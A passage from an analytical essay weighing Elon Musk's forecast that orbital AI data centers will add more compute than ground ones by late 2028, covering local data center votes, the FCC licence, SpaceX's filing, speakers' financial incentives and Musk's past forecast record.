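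The estimate is not the share of capacity that will never be built. A state can tighten its rules by charging data centers more for electricity or limiting their water use, and most projects could go ahead under either. Planned capacity also includes projects that would never have been built anyway, so a moratorium on them would not reduce what the industry builds. TechRadar has reported that half of planned projects are being delayed, stalled or canceled, and that US utilities now make developers prove that a data center is real before they connect it.

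Even on the harshest reading, 45 percent is too little to make the forecast true for the whole world. Epoch AI puts the US share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72 percent. If the same share holds for new capacity in late 2028, and the states in Goldman's estimate block everything planned there, then the fraction of the world's new compute without a site is:

0.45 × 0.72 ≈ 0.32

If none of those projects moved to another state or country, and somebody launched every stranded chip, orbit would receive 32 percent of the world's new compute. For orbit to receive more than half, American states would have to block more than 69 percent of US capacity (0.5 ÷ 0.72), again with nothing moving elsewhere. Launching even the 32 percent would take 1.6 to 5.5 gigawatts of satellites a month, far more than any plausible number of Starship flights could carry.

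The timing of the votes also weakens their effect on 2028. A large campus commonly takes about two years to build, so many campuses opening in late 2028 already have their permits or are close to getting them. Two Texas sites now under construction, Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, are planned to reach 1.8 and 6.4 gigawatts. Their combined capacity equals at least two months of worldwide additions at the mid-2026 rate. A freeze on new permits would mostly reduce what opens in 2029 and later. That is more consistent with Musk's August remark about orbit becoming the only way to scale AI sometime in 2029 than with orbital additions overtaking those on Earth around the end of 2028.

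### Corio's case for staying on the ground

Corio spoke at the Napa Valley summit before the elections, but her argument is also a case against the view that the results prove Musk right. She said that permits and interconnection studies, not a lack of power, delay builders, and she blamed much of the local backlash on newer, less experienced developers, whom she didn't name. According to TechRadar, she offered Google's own conduct as the alternative. Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states and posts restoration bonds (money set aside to restore a site). It has also stopped asking local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements, which had kept residents from learning who was planning to build near them.

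The claim about power is defensible, even though many developers complain that they can't get any. Utilities build a grid for the few hours of highest demand in the year, so it has spare capacity most of the time. A data center that can cut its consumption in those hours needs less new equipment. Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI have started an alliance to promote data centers that do this. Projects are often held up by the interconnection study, in which the utility works out whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, what it must add and who will pay. Developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once, and each application takes up engineers' time. When one drops out, the utility may have to redo its calculations for the others. Better rules could shorten the queue of applications without any new power plants.

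Equipment is a harder limit, and Corio doesn't mention it in the reported remarks. In 2025, American buyers commonly waited more than two years for a large power transformer, which a big data center needs to draw power from a high-voltage line. At that rate, a transformer ordered today would arrive in 2029, regardless of what regulators decided. But most developers who will open sites in late 2028 have already ordered theirs, and this kind of shortage slows construction on Earth without stopping it.

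The votes give mixed support to her claim about conduct. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of the largest data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. These guarantees are similar to what Google says it offers. But only five of the 41 measures imposed conditions that a well-behaved developer might satisfy, and 17 were bans, which apply to Google as much as to a newcomer.

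Established companies have also met resistance. TechRadar gives Oracle as an example, and Meta in Piqua is a clearer one, since Meta has been building data centers for well over a decade. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the outline for the village's negotiations with EdgeConneX, another experienced builder. Corio could answer that these companies behaved badly despite their experience, or that they met resistance because of how others behaved. Either may be true, but then good conduct by Google won't be enough to win it consent.

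Corio is probably right that Earth still has physical room for data centers, but too hopeful about how quickly politeness and prepayment will make sites available. Her diagnosis also helps Musk's case more than she may have intended. Money and time would fix a shortage of power plants, but if the main obstacle is that residents don't want data centers nearby, putting the computers in orbit avoids those residents' objection entirely.

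### SpaceX's own plans, and everyone else's countries

SpaceX has the most to gain if building on Earth is blocked, but it doesn't seem to expect that soon. It plans to add about 10 gigawatts of ground compute in 2027 and to install twice as much power and cooling. It probably wouldn't do that if it thought permits were about to become impossible to get.

The two views are consistent if Musk expects building on land to remain possible through 2027 and sites to run short after that as demand keeps growing. He would then have reason to build as much as possible first. But if SpaceX is still building quickly on land at the end of 2028, the narrow version of the forecast, which covers only its own computers, becomes harder to meet.

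American votes also don't bind other countries. More than a quarter of the world's AI computing power is already outside the United States, and other governments may welcome projects that Ohio rejects. Building abroad can be difficult because the US government restricts exports of advanced chips, some customers want their data kept at home, and foreign grids also have queues. But a company that can't build in Texas would presumably consider Canada or Norway before low Earth orbit, since a data center in either country would cost about as much as one in Texas and technicians could still reach it. A shortage of places to build would push most new computing into orbit by 2028 only if most countries with spare power and land refused data centers at about the same time, and nothing in the November results makes that likely.

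### Orbit needs permission too

Satellites don't face local votes, but they need licenses. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission controls the radio frequencies that satellites use, and SpaceX applied to it on 30 January 2026 for a system of up to a million satellites. The FCC normally considers rival applications together in a "processing round". SpaceX asked it to waive that rule, arguing that the company's launch record made the benefits of orbital compute "foreseeable rather than speculative". Less than four months later, SpaceX warned investors that the same system might never be commercially viable.

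On 25 November the FCC approved part of the application, with conditions, and deferred the rest. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026), the approved orbits lie between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, but SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000. The radio links are only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, and SpaceX must accept interference from other users and cause none. The satellites will mainly communicate by laser, for which the FCC does not assign frequencies.

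The decision on a million satellites took ten months, while a single data center can wait years for a grid connection. That speed is the best evidence that orbit offers a way around the politics of building on land. One federal agency decided, and objectors could comment but not vote.

The license provides almost no evidence about whether SpaceX will meet Musk's date. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The FCC sets these deadlines to stop companies from hoarding frequencies, and SpaceX could miss Musk's date by a decade and still keep the license.

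The number of satellites would become a limit only if Musk turned out to be right. A million AI1 satellites at 120 kilowatts each would provide 120 gigawatts of compute. If half the world's new chips went to orbit, SpaceX would have to launch 20,800 to 70,800 satellites a month and would use up the license in 14 to 48 months. It would then have to apply again or build bigger satellites.

Opponents raised three kinds of objection: debris and collisions, damage to the atmosphere, and harm to astronomy. The collision risk comes partly from crowding, because every operator wants the sunny dawn-dusk orbits. Nine companies around the world have announced plans for orbital data centers, though the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's. Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Kuiper, and the satellite internet company Viasat opposed SpaceX's application over debris and collision risks. Both compete with SpaceX,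 but the risk is real. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed and could no longer steer, 10,000 dead satellites would be crossing the paths of the rest.

The Secure World Foundation, a space sustainability group, asked the FCC to examine the effects of so many launches and of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, petitioned for a full environmental review of all the orbital data center proposals. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval because the satellites would interfere with telescopes the government had spent decades funding. The FCC answered that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. Smith quotes the astronomers as complaining that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account. Opponents may still sue, and a court-ordered environmental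 review could delay the satellites by a year or more.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its private companies do in space, and requires it to authorize and continuously supervise their activities. The US government is therefore responsible for Starmind. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek for *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) that the United States must also have "due regard" for other countries' interests. He thinks decisions with global consequences should not be made through one country's licensing alone, and would involve the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's committee on outer space. For now, other countries can protest and negotiate but can't veto an American license, so they have little power to slow Starmind down before 2028.

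Launch approvals are the permits most likely to limit computing in orbit. Adding computing there as fast as SpaceX plans to add it on the ground would take about twelve times as many Starship launches as regulators had cleared for Texas and Florida at the start of 2026. Each launch temporarily closes airspace and nearby waters, and people living miles away can hear it. Raising the limit twelvefold within two years would require approval from federal agencies and at least tolerance from coastal towns, and voters in both states have just shown little patience for data centers.

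The FCC's approval will make the forecast easier to check because, Newsweek reports, SpaceX must state every 1 January and 1 July how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation. The report due on 1 January 2029 should give a count for almost exactly the date in Musk's post.

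## What the speakers stand to gain, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Musk is SpaceX's largest shareholder, and Corio's job is to find electricity for data centers on the ground. Both had reasons to make their claims whether or not the claims were true. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than the same statements from someone with no stake, but that doesn't make either claim false.

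Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how much less. The odds that a claim is true, after someone makes it, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

*chance the speaker would say it if it were true ÷ chance the speaker would say it if it were false*

Suppose a reader gives Musk's forecast a 10 percent chance before hearing who made it. An engineer with no stake might make such a forecast 60 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. The engineer is six times as likely to make it if it is true, so hearing it from the engineer should raise the reader's estimate to 40 percent. A chief executive with shares to support might make it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. That ratio is only about 1.2, so the estimate should rise to about 12 percent. In this invented example, a forecast from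 someone with a financial interest leaves the reader's estimate mostly unchanged, and the interest gives no reason to believe the opposite.

A forecaster's record is useful because it shows how often similar claims have come true. But it can't replace examining the particular case, since the number of rockets needed doesn't depend on who makes the forecast.

### Who gains from orbit and who from the ground

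SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its stock market filing, lists about 6.1 billion shares in Musk's name. He can vote all of them, but 1.3 billion become fully his only if SpaceX meets certain targets. The other 4.8 billion were worth about $640 billion at the listing price of $135, or roughly $700 billion by the rounder count in Fortune (2026). Each 1 percent change in the share price therefore changes the value of those shares by more than $6 billion.

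Orbital computing accounts for some of that price, though nobody can say how much. Investors were also buying AI on the ground, so Electrek (2026) went too far when it complained in May that SpaceX was listing at almost 100 times its revenue mostly because of unproven industries such as data centers in space. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that AI made up 93 percent of the $28.5 trillion market SpaceX told investors it could address. But in the filing SpaceX assigns only $2.4 trillion of that to AI infrastructure, the category that would include computing satellites, and $22.7 trillion to business software. Wall's *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says* (2026) reports that Musk told employees in August that AI would be 99 percent of SpaceX's value within five years. So far, nearly all of SpaceX's AI income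 has come from its business on the ground.

Musk also has a pay award linked to orbital compute. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), a summary of the prospectus, describes an award of about 302 million shares, worth some $154 billion if SpaceX reaches a market value of about $6.6 trillion and its orbital data centers deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. That is a thousand times the company's long-term goal of 100 gigawatts a year and roughly 30 times the world's average electricity use. Even the most demanding reading of Musk's forecast, 17 gigawatts a month, is only 0.2 percent of the award's target. The award gives Musk a reason to promote orbital compute, but not to name 2028. A larger award of a billion shares depends on a Mars colony of a million people. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) gives the combined value of the two awards at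 their top targets.

His political spending is small by comparison. Open Magazine's *‘My Space Lasers Didn’t Work’* cites an NBC News figure of about $250 million, while Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk spent nearly $500 million on the midterms and lost big* gives almost twice as much. The figures probably differ because NBC's covers Republican congressional campaigns, while the larger one covers everything Musk spent to help Republicans in the midterms, which could include state races and general party groups. Even $500 million is less than he gains or loses when SpaceX's shares move by 0.1 percent. The defeat gave him a new reason to praise computers in orbit, since American towns can't vote on them, but he had posted the forecast three days earlier.

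Musk's interest also makes the forecast somewhat more likely to come true. He controls 82.4 percent of the votes at SpaceX, so he can order the company to put its chips on satellites even when they would earn more on the ground. If the forecast covers only SpaceX's own computers, it is partly a statement of what he intends to do. He has no such power over the rest of the world's data centers.

Corio's incentives are mixed. Her job as head of data center energy matters more if data centers stay on Earth, and Google wants faster permits, so it benefits if people believe permits are the main obstacle. However, TechRadar points out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held 6.11 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, and that Suncatcher needs cheap SpaceX launches. SpaceX has since issued new shares to buy xAI and to list on the stock market. Unless Alphabet bought more, it probably now owns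 between 4.5 and 5 percent, worth about $85 billion. Corio's remark therefore went against one of her employer's investments, but this deserves little weight, because an energy executive giving advice at a conference was probably not thinking about Alphabet's shareholdings.

Analysts at Barclays and Deutsche Bank are a better example of people speaking against their interest. The filing lists both banks among the underwriters that helped sell SpaceX's shares, yet their analysts estimate that orbital capacity costs several times as much as capacity on the ground. Banks are supposed to keep their analysts separate from the staff who sell shares, but few analysts would invent bad news about such a large client. Their estimates deserve more trust than similar ones from Jim Chanos, who makes money when the stocks he bets against fall, or opposite ones from Shaun Maguire, whose firm owns SpaceX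 shares.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX wrote in the filing: "We expect to begin deploying our orbital AI compute satellites as early as 2028." Even if deployment began on 1 January 2028, SpaceX would have only twelve months to go from its first satellites to adding more compute in orbit than is added on the ground.

The filing also includes a condition that Musk left out of his post: "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." SpaceX has not yet flown a Starship upper stage twice. The company warned that orbital compute relies on unproven technology and might never be profitable. It also said that cheaper energy on Earth, perhaps from better nuclear power, could remove much of the reason for going to orbit, and that existing data centers might be enough if demand for AI slowed. SpaceX told investors that the timeline for its goal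 of launching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Much of the difference in tone comes from the law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, and its directors and banks must show that they checked the statement with reasonable care to avoid liability. European rules are broadly similar. In SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the company and its European underwriters each accept responsibility for the contents.

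An investor who sues over a post on X generally has to prove that the writer deceived people knowingly or recklessly. American law further protects forecasts by listed companies and their executives, so an investor may have to show that Musk actually knew the forecast was false. That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. The same forecast would therefore have been much riskier for SpaceX in the June filing than it was for Musk on X in October.

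But SpaceX also had a reason to sound gloomy in the filing. The Star notes that the law requires companies to list their risks, and that doing so shields them from later lawsuits. SpaceX's lawyers sometimes overstated those risks. They wrote that nobody had operated AI compute in orbit or even tried to, although Starcloud had put an Nvidia H100 chip there the previous November. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX is more confident, describing orbital compute as a very hard problem "that only we can solve at scale in the near term". Within a week of the amended filing, CNA's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026) quoted a similar boast and reported, from unnamed sources close to the company, that SpaceX was aiming for tests in orbit by the end of 2027. That is earlier than the start SpaceX had given investors, though the earlier date may apply only to tests.

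Musk's schedule and the filing's could differ by much less than a year. On 24 August Musk promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027, and the filing allows for a start in January 2028. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) argues that the difference is at least a year. Musk and the filing conflict more over what follows the first launch, because Musk promised "significant scale in 2028" and SpaceX did not promise investors any scale by any date.

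A commentary on SpaceWar sees another contradiction in SpaceX's contract to rent ground computing to Anthropic until May 2029. It argues that SpaceX would not sign such a long lease if it really expected orbit to take over in two to three years. This argument is weak because, according to the filing, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. An existing data center can also keep earning rent long after most new computers go into orbit.

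SpaceX's building plans are better evidence of when it expects large volumes. Ehsan reports that the company has announced a $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana, with a first launch in 2029 at the earliest, and Terafab's large chip plant is due to start volume production in 2030. Both projects suggest that SpaceX is serious about orbit, but neither can help it by the end of 2028. The company also warned that it might launch its own payloads before those of its government and commercial customers to meet its orbital goals. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so delaying customers' launches could be expensive.

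### Has Musk's date moved?

Musk began to put dates on orbital compute in November 2025, when he told an investment forum in Washington that satellites would be the cheapest way to run AI within four or five years. He had shortened his timeline by January, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that space-based AI was a "no-brainer" and achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Jin (2026), in *Маск назвал 2029 год важнейшим для ИИ*, reports that he said much the same about cost in February, when SpaceX took over xAI.

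| Date | Claim | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Orbit will be the cheapest place to run AI | November 2029 to November 2030 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | AI in space is a "no-brainer", achievable in two to three years | January 2028 to January 2029 | Not yet due |
| February 2026 | Computing will cost less in space than on the ground | February 2028 to February 2029 | Not yet due |
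| February 2026 | SpaceX will launch more AI each year than the total on Earth | Early 2031 | Not yet due |
| 14 August 2026 | Orbit will be the only way to keep scaling AI | Some point in 2029 | Not yet due |
| 24 August 2026 | A rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips will launch | Last quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| 24 August 2026 | Orbital compute will reach "significant scale" | 2028 | Too vague to score |
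| 31 October 2026 | Orbit will add more compute each month than the ground | Around the end of 2028 | Not yet due |

None of these deadlines has passed, so Musk has no track record yet on orbital compute itself. The dates have moved earlier. Between November and January, the date for lower cost moved up by almost two years, and the first launch has moved from 2028, the date in the filing, to late 2027. Insider Monkey's *Musk Moves Up SpaceX (SPCX)’s Orbital Data Center Timeline, Again*, which relies on Bloomberg, describes the same trend in its headline. Since January, the end of the forecast period has stayed at around the end of 2028. This is mildly encouraging, since the usual sign of an empty forecast is a date that always stays the same number of years away.

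But Musk's claim has changed. In January and February he talked mainly about economics, in August about the lack of an alternative, and in October about quantity. If power and permits ran short on the ground, companies could add more compute in orbit than on Earth even if it were no cheaper there, so the cost claims and the October forecast are best judged separately in 2029. The cost claims look likely to fail, because even the most optimistic detailed estimate puts cost parity no earlier than mid-2029.

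### How his older forecasts turned out

Musk's earlier forecasts about rockets, satellites and cars have had time to succeed or fail.

| Forecast | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy's first flight (April 2011) | Around the start of 2013 | It flew in February 2018 |
| Starlink service (January 2015) | In about five years | Public testing began in October 2020 |
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York (October 2016) | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
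| More than a million Tesla robotaxis (April 2019) | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and began a small service in June 2025 |
| Starship reaches orbit (September 2019) | Within six months | It reached orbit in September 2026 |
| Up to 100 Falcon launches in a year (August 2022) | 2023 | SpaceX made 96 |

These well-known cases can't give a reliable success rate, because they aren't a complete count and people remember spectacular misses better than modest successes. They do suggest that Musk's forecasts are far more accurate when they involve doing more of something that already works. His forecast for Falcon launches was only 4 percent too high, and SpaceX had by then been reusing boosters for more than five years. His worst forecasts were for Starship and self-driving, where engineers still had to solve the main problem.

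He has also made some accurate predictions in 2026. He told employees in August that AI would probably bring in more revenue than the rest of SpaceX from September, and by November it accounted for more than half of the company's revenue. SpaceX expected Starship to start delivering satellites to orbit in the second half of the year, and Starship did so in September.

When Musk has missed a date, the product has usually still arrived. Falcon Heavy came five years late and then flew 11 times without a failure, according to the filing. Orbital computing could likewise succeed, but later than his 2028 forecast.

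The October forecast gave SpaceX 26 months. The table shows how long the work would take if it slipped by the same proportion as each of three earlier forecasts.

| If it slips like | Actual wait ÷ promised wait | Orbit overtakes the ground in |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink service | 1.15 | Spring 2029 |
| Falcon Heavy | About 3.9 | Spring 2035 |
| Starship reaching orbit | 14 | 2057 |

The range is too wide to serve as a forecast. But even if the October forecast slipped only as much as Starlink, the least delayed of the three, it would miss the end of 2028 by about four months. It is also harder to meet, because SpaceX must first make a new kind of satellite work and then build it in enormous numbers.

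Starlink also shows that a project can arrive nearly on time and still be much smaller than planned. A leaked internal SpaceX projection from 2015 put Starlink's 2025 revenue at more than $30 billion, from over 40 million subscribers. In the filing, SpaceX reports 2025 revenue of $11.4 billion for the part of the business that includes Starlink, and 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. That is a very successful business, but it has about 38 percent of the projected revenue and 26 percent of the projected subscribers. A similar shortfall would matter a lot here, because Musk has forecast a quantity as well as a date.

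The skeptics' records are mixed too. Chanos became famous for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and later lost money for years by betting against Tesla. 凤凰网 quotes him mocking a Starship test because SpaceX did not intend it to reach a full orbit, an objection that no longer applies. Google planned to launch its Suncatcher prototypes by early 2027 and launched the first in October 2026. Corio gave no date with her cost figure, so she has made no checkable forecast.

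### What other executives think

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called orbital data centers "ridiculous" under current conditions, TechRadar reports. He and Musk argued about them in public in July. Summarizing that dispute, Jin writes that large fleets need cheap reusable launches and mass-produced satellites, which may not exist until the 2030s. Those are sound reasons, but Altman's view also fits his company's interests, since OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and depends on data centers on the ground.

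Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, sees little point in data centers in space. According to 凤凰网, he argues that electricity is a small part of what a data center costs to run, so saving on it can't make up for transport, maintenance and slower communication. He is right about electricity, which accounts for only about a tenth of the five-year cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity on the ground. His point about delay is weaker. A signal takes about two milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 kilometers overhead, and even with relays through other satellites, the delay would be short compared with the seconds an AI model often needs to answer. SoftBank has invested heavily in OpenAI and its data centers on the ground, so Son, too, has a financial stake in the question.

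Jeff Bezos thinks orbital data centers will take about 20 years to become cheaper than those on the ground, 凤凰网 reports. He shares Musk's basic reasoning about constant sunlight and differs mainly on timing. His view deserves particular attention because his rocket company, Blue Origin, wants to launch 51,600 computing satellites, and he would gain from persuading investors that the market is close. But his caution may also partly serve his interests, since Blue Origin is well behind SpaceX and would benefit if customers waited.

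Nvidia is the large company outside SpaceX most favorable to computing in orbit. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the stage with Musk at the November 2025 forum and called the idea a dream. He liked the thought that a rack in space might shed most of its weight, which is largely cooling equipment. Nvidia has since prepared a version of its Rubin hardware for orbit, and has invested in Starcloud. This shows that Nvidia takes the market seriously, but it is weak evidence about the date in Musk's forecast. Nvidia sells its chips whether they go to Texas or into space, and designing a special rack costs very little compared with what the company earns.

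| Who | Main interest | Interest favors | View favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | SpaceX shares worth about $640 billion | Orbit | Orbit, by about the end of 2028 |
| Maguire | His firm's SpaceX shares | Orbit | Orbit |
| Corio | Power for Google's data centers, though Alphabet owns SpaceX shares | Mostly the ground | The ground for now |
| Chanos | Profits when stocks fall | The ground | The ground |
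| Barclays and Deutsche Bank | Selling SpaceX's shares | Orbit | The ground for now |
| Altman | OpenAI's data centers | The ground | The ground for now |
| Son | SoftBank's investments in OpenAI | The ground | The ground |
| Bezos | Blue Origin's planned satellites | Orbit | The ground for about 20 years |
| Huang | Chip sales to both | Neither | Orbit eventually |

Only Bezos and the two banks hold views that go against their main interests, and all three expect computing in orbit to take longer than Musk predicts.

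SpaceX's investors as a group don't seem to fully believe Maguire's projections, which Musk thought might be too low even before counting any computers in orbit. Maguire projects $536 billion of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation in 2028. SpaceX's market value of about $1.8 trillion is less than three and a half times that, which is a very low price for a company growing so fast. Heavy spending on chips and the risk that rents will fall explain some of the discount. The share price can't be converted into odds for the end of 2028, because it reflects everything SpaceX does. But investors would probably be paying a good deal more if most of them expected more AI computing to be added in orbit than on Earth within about two years.
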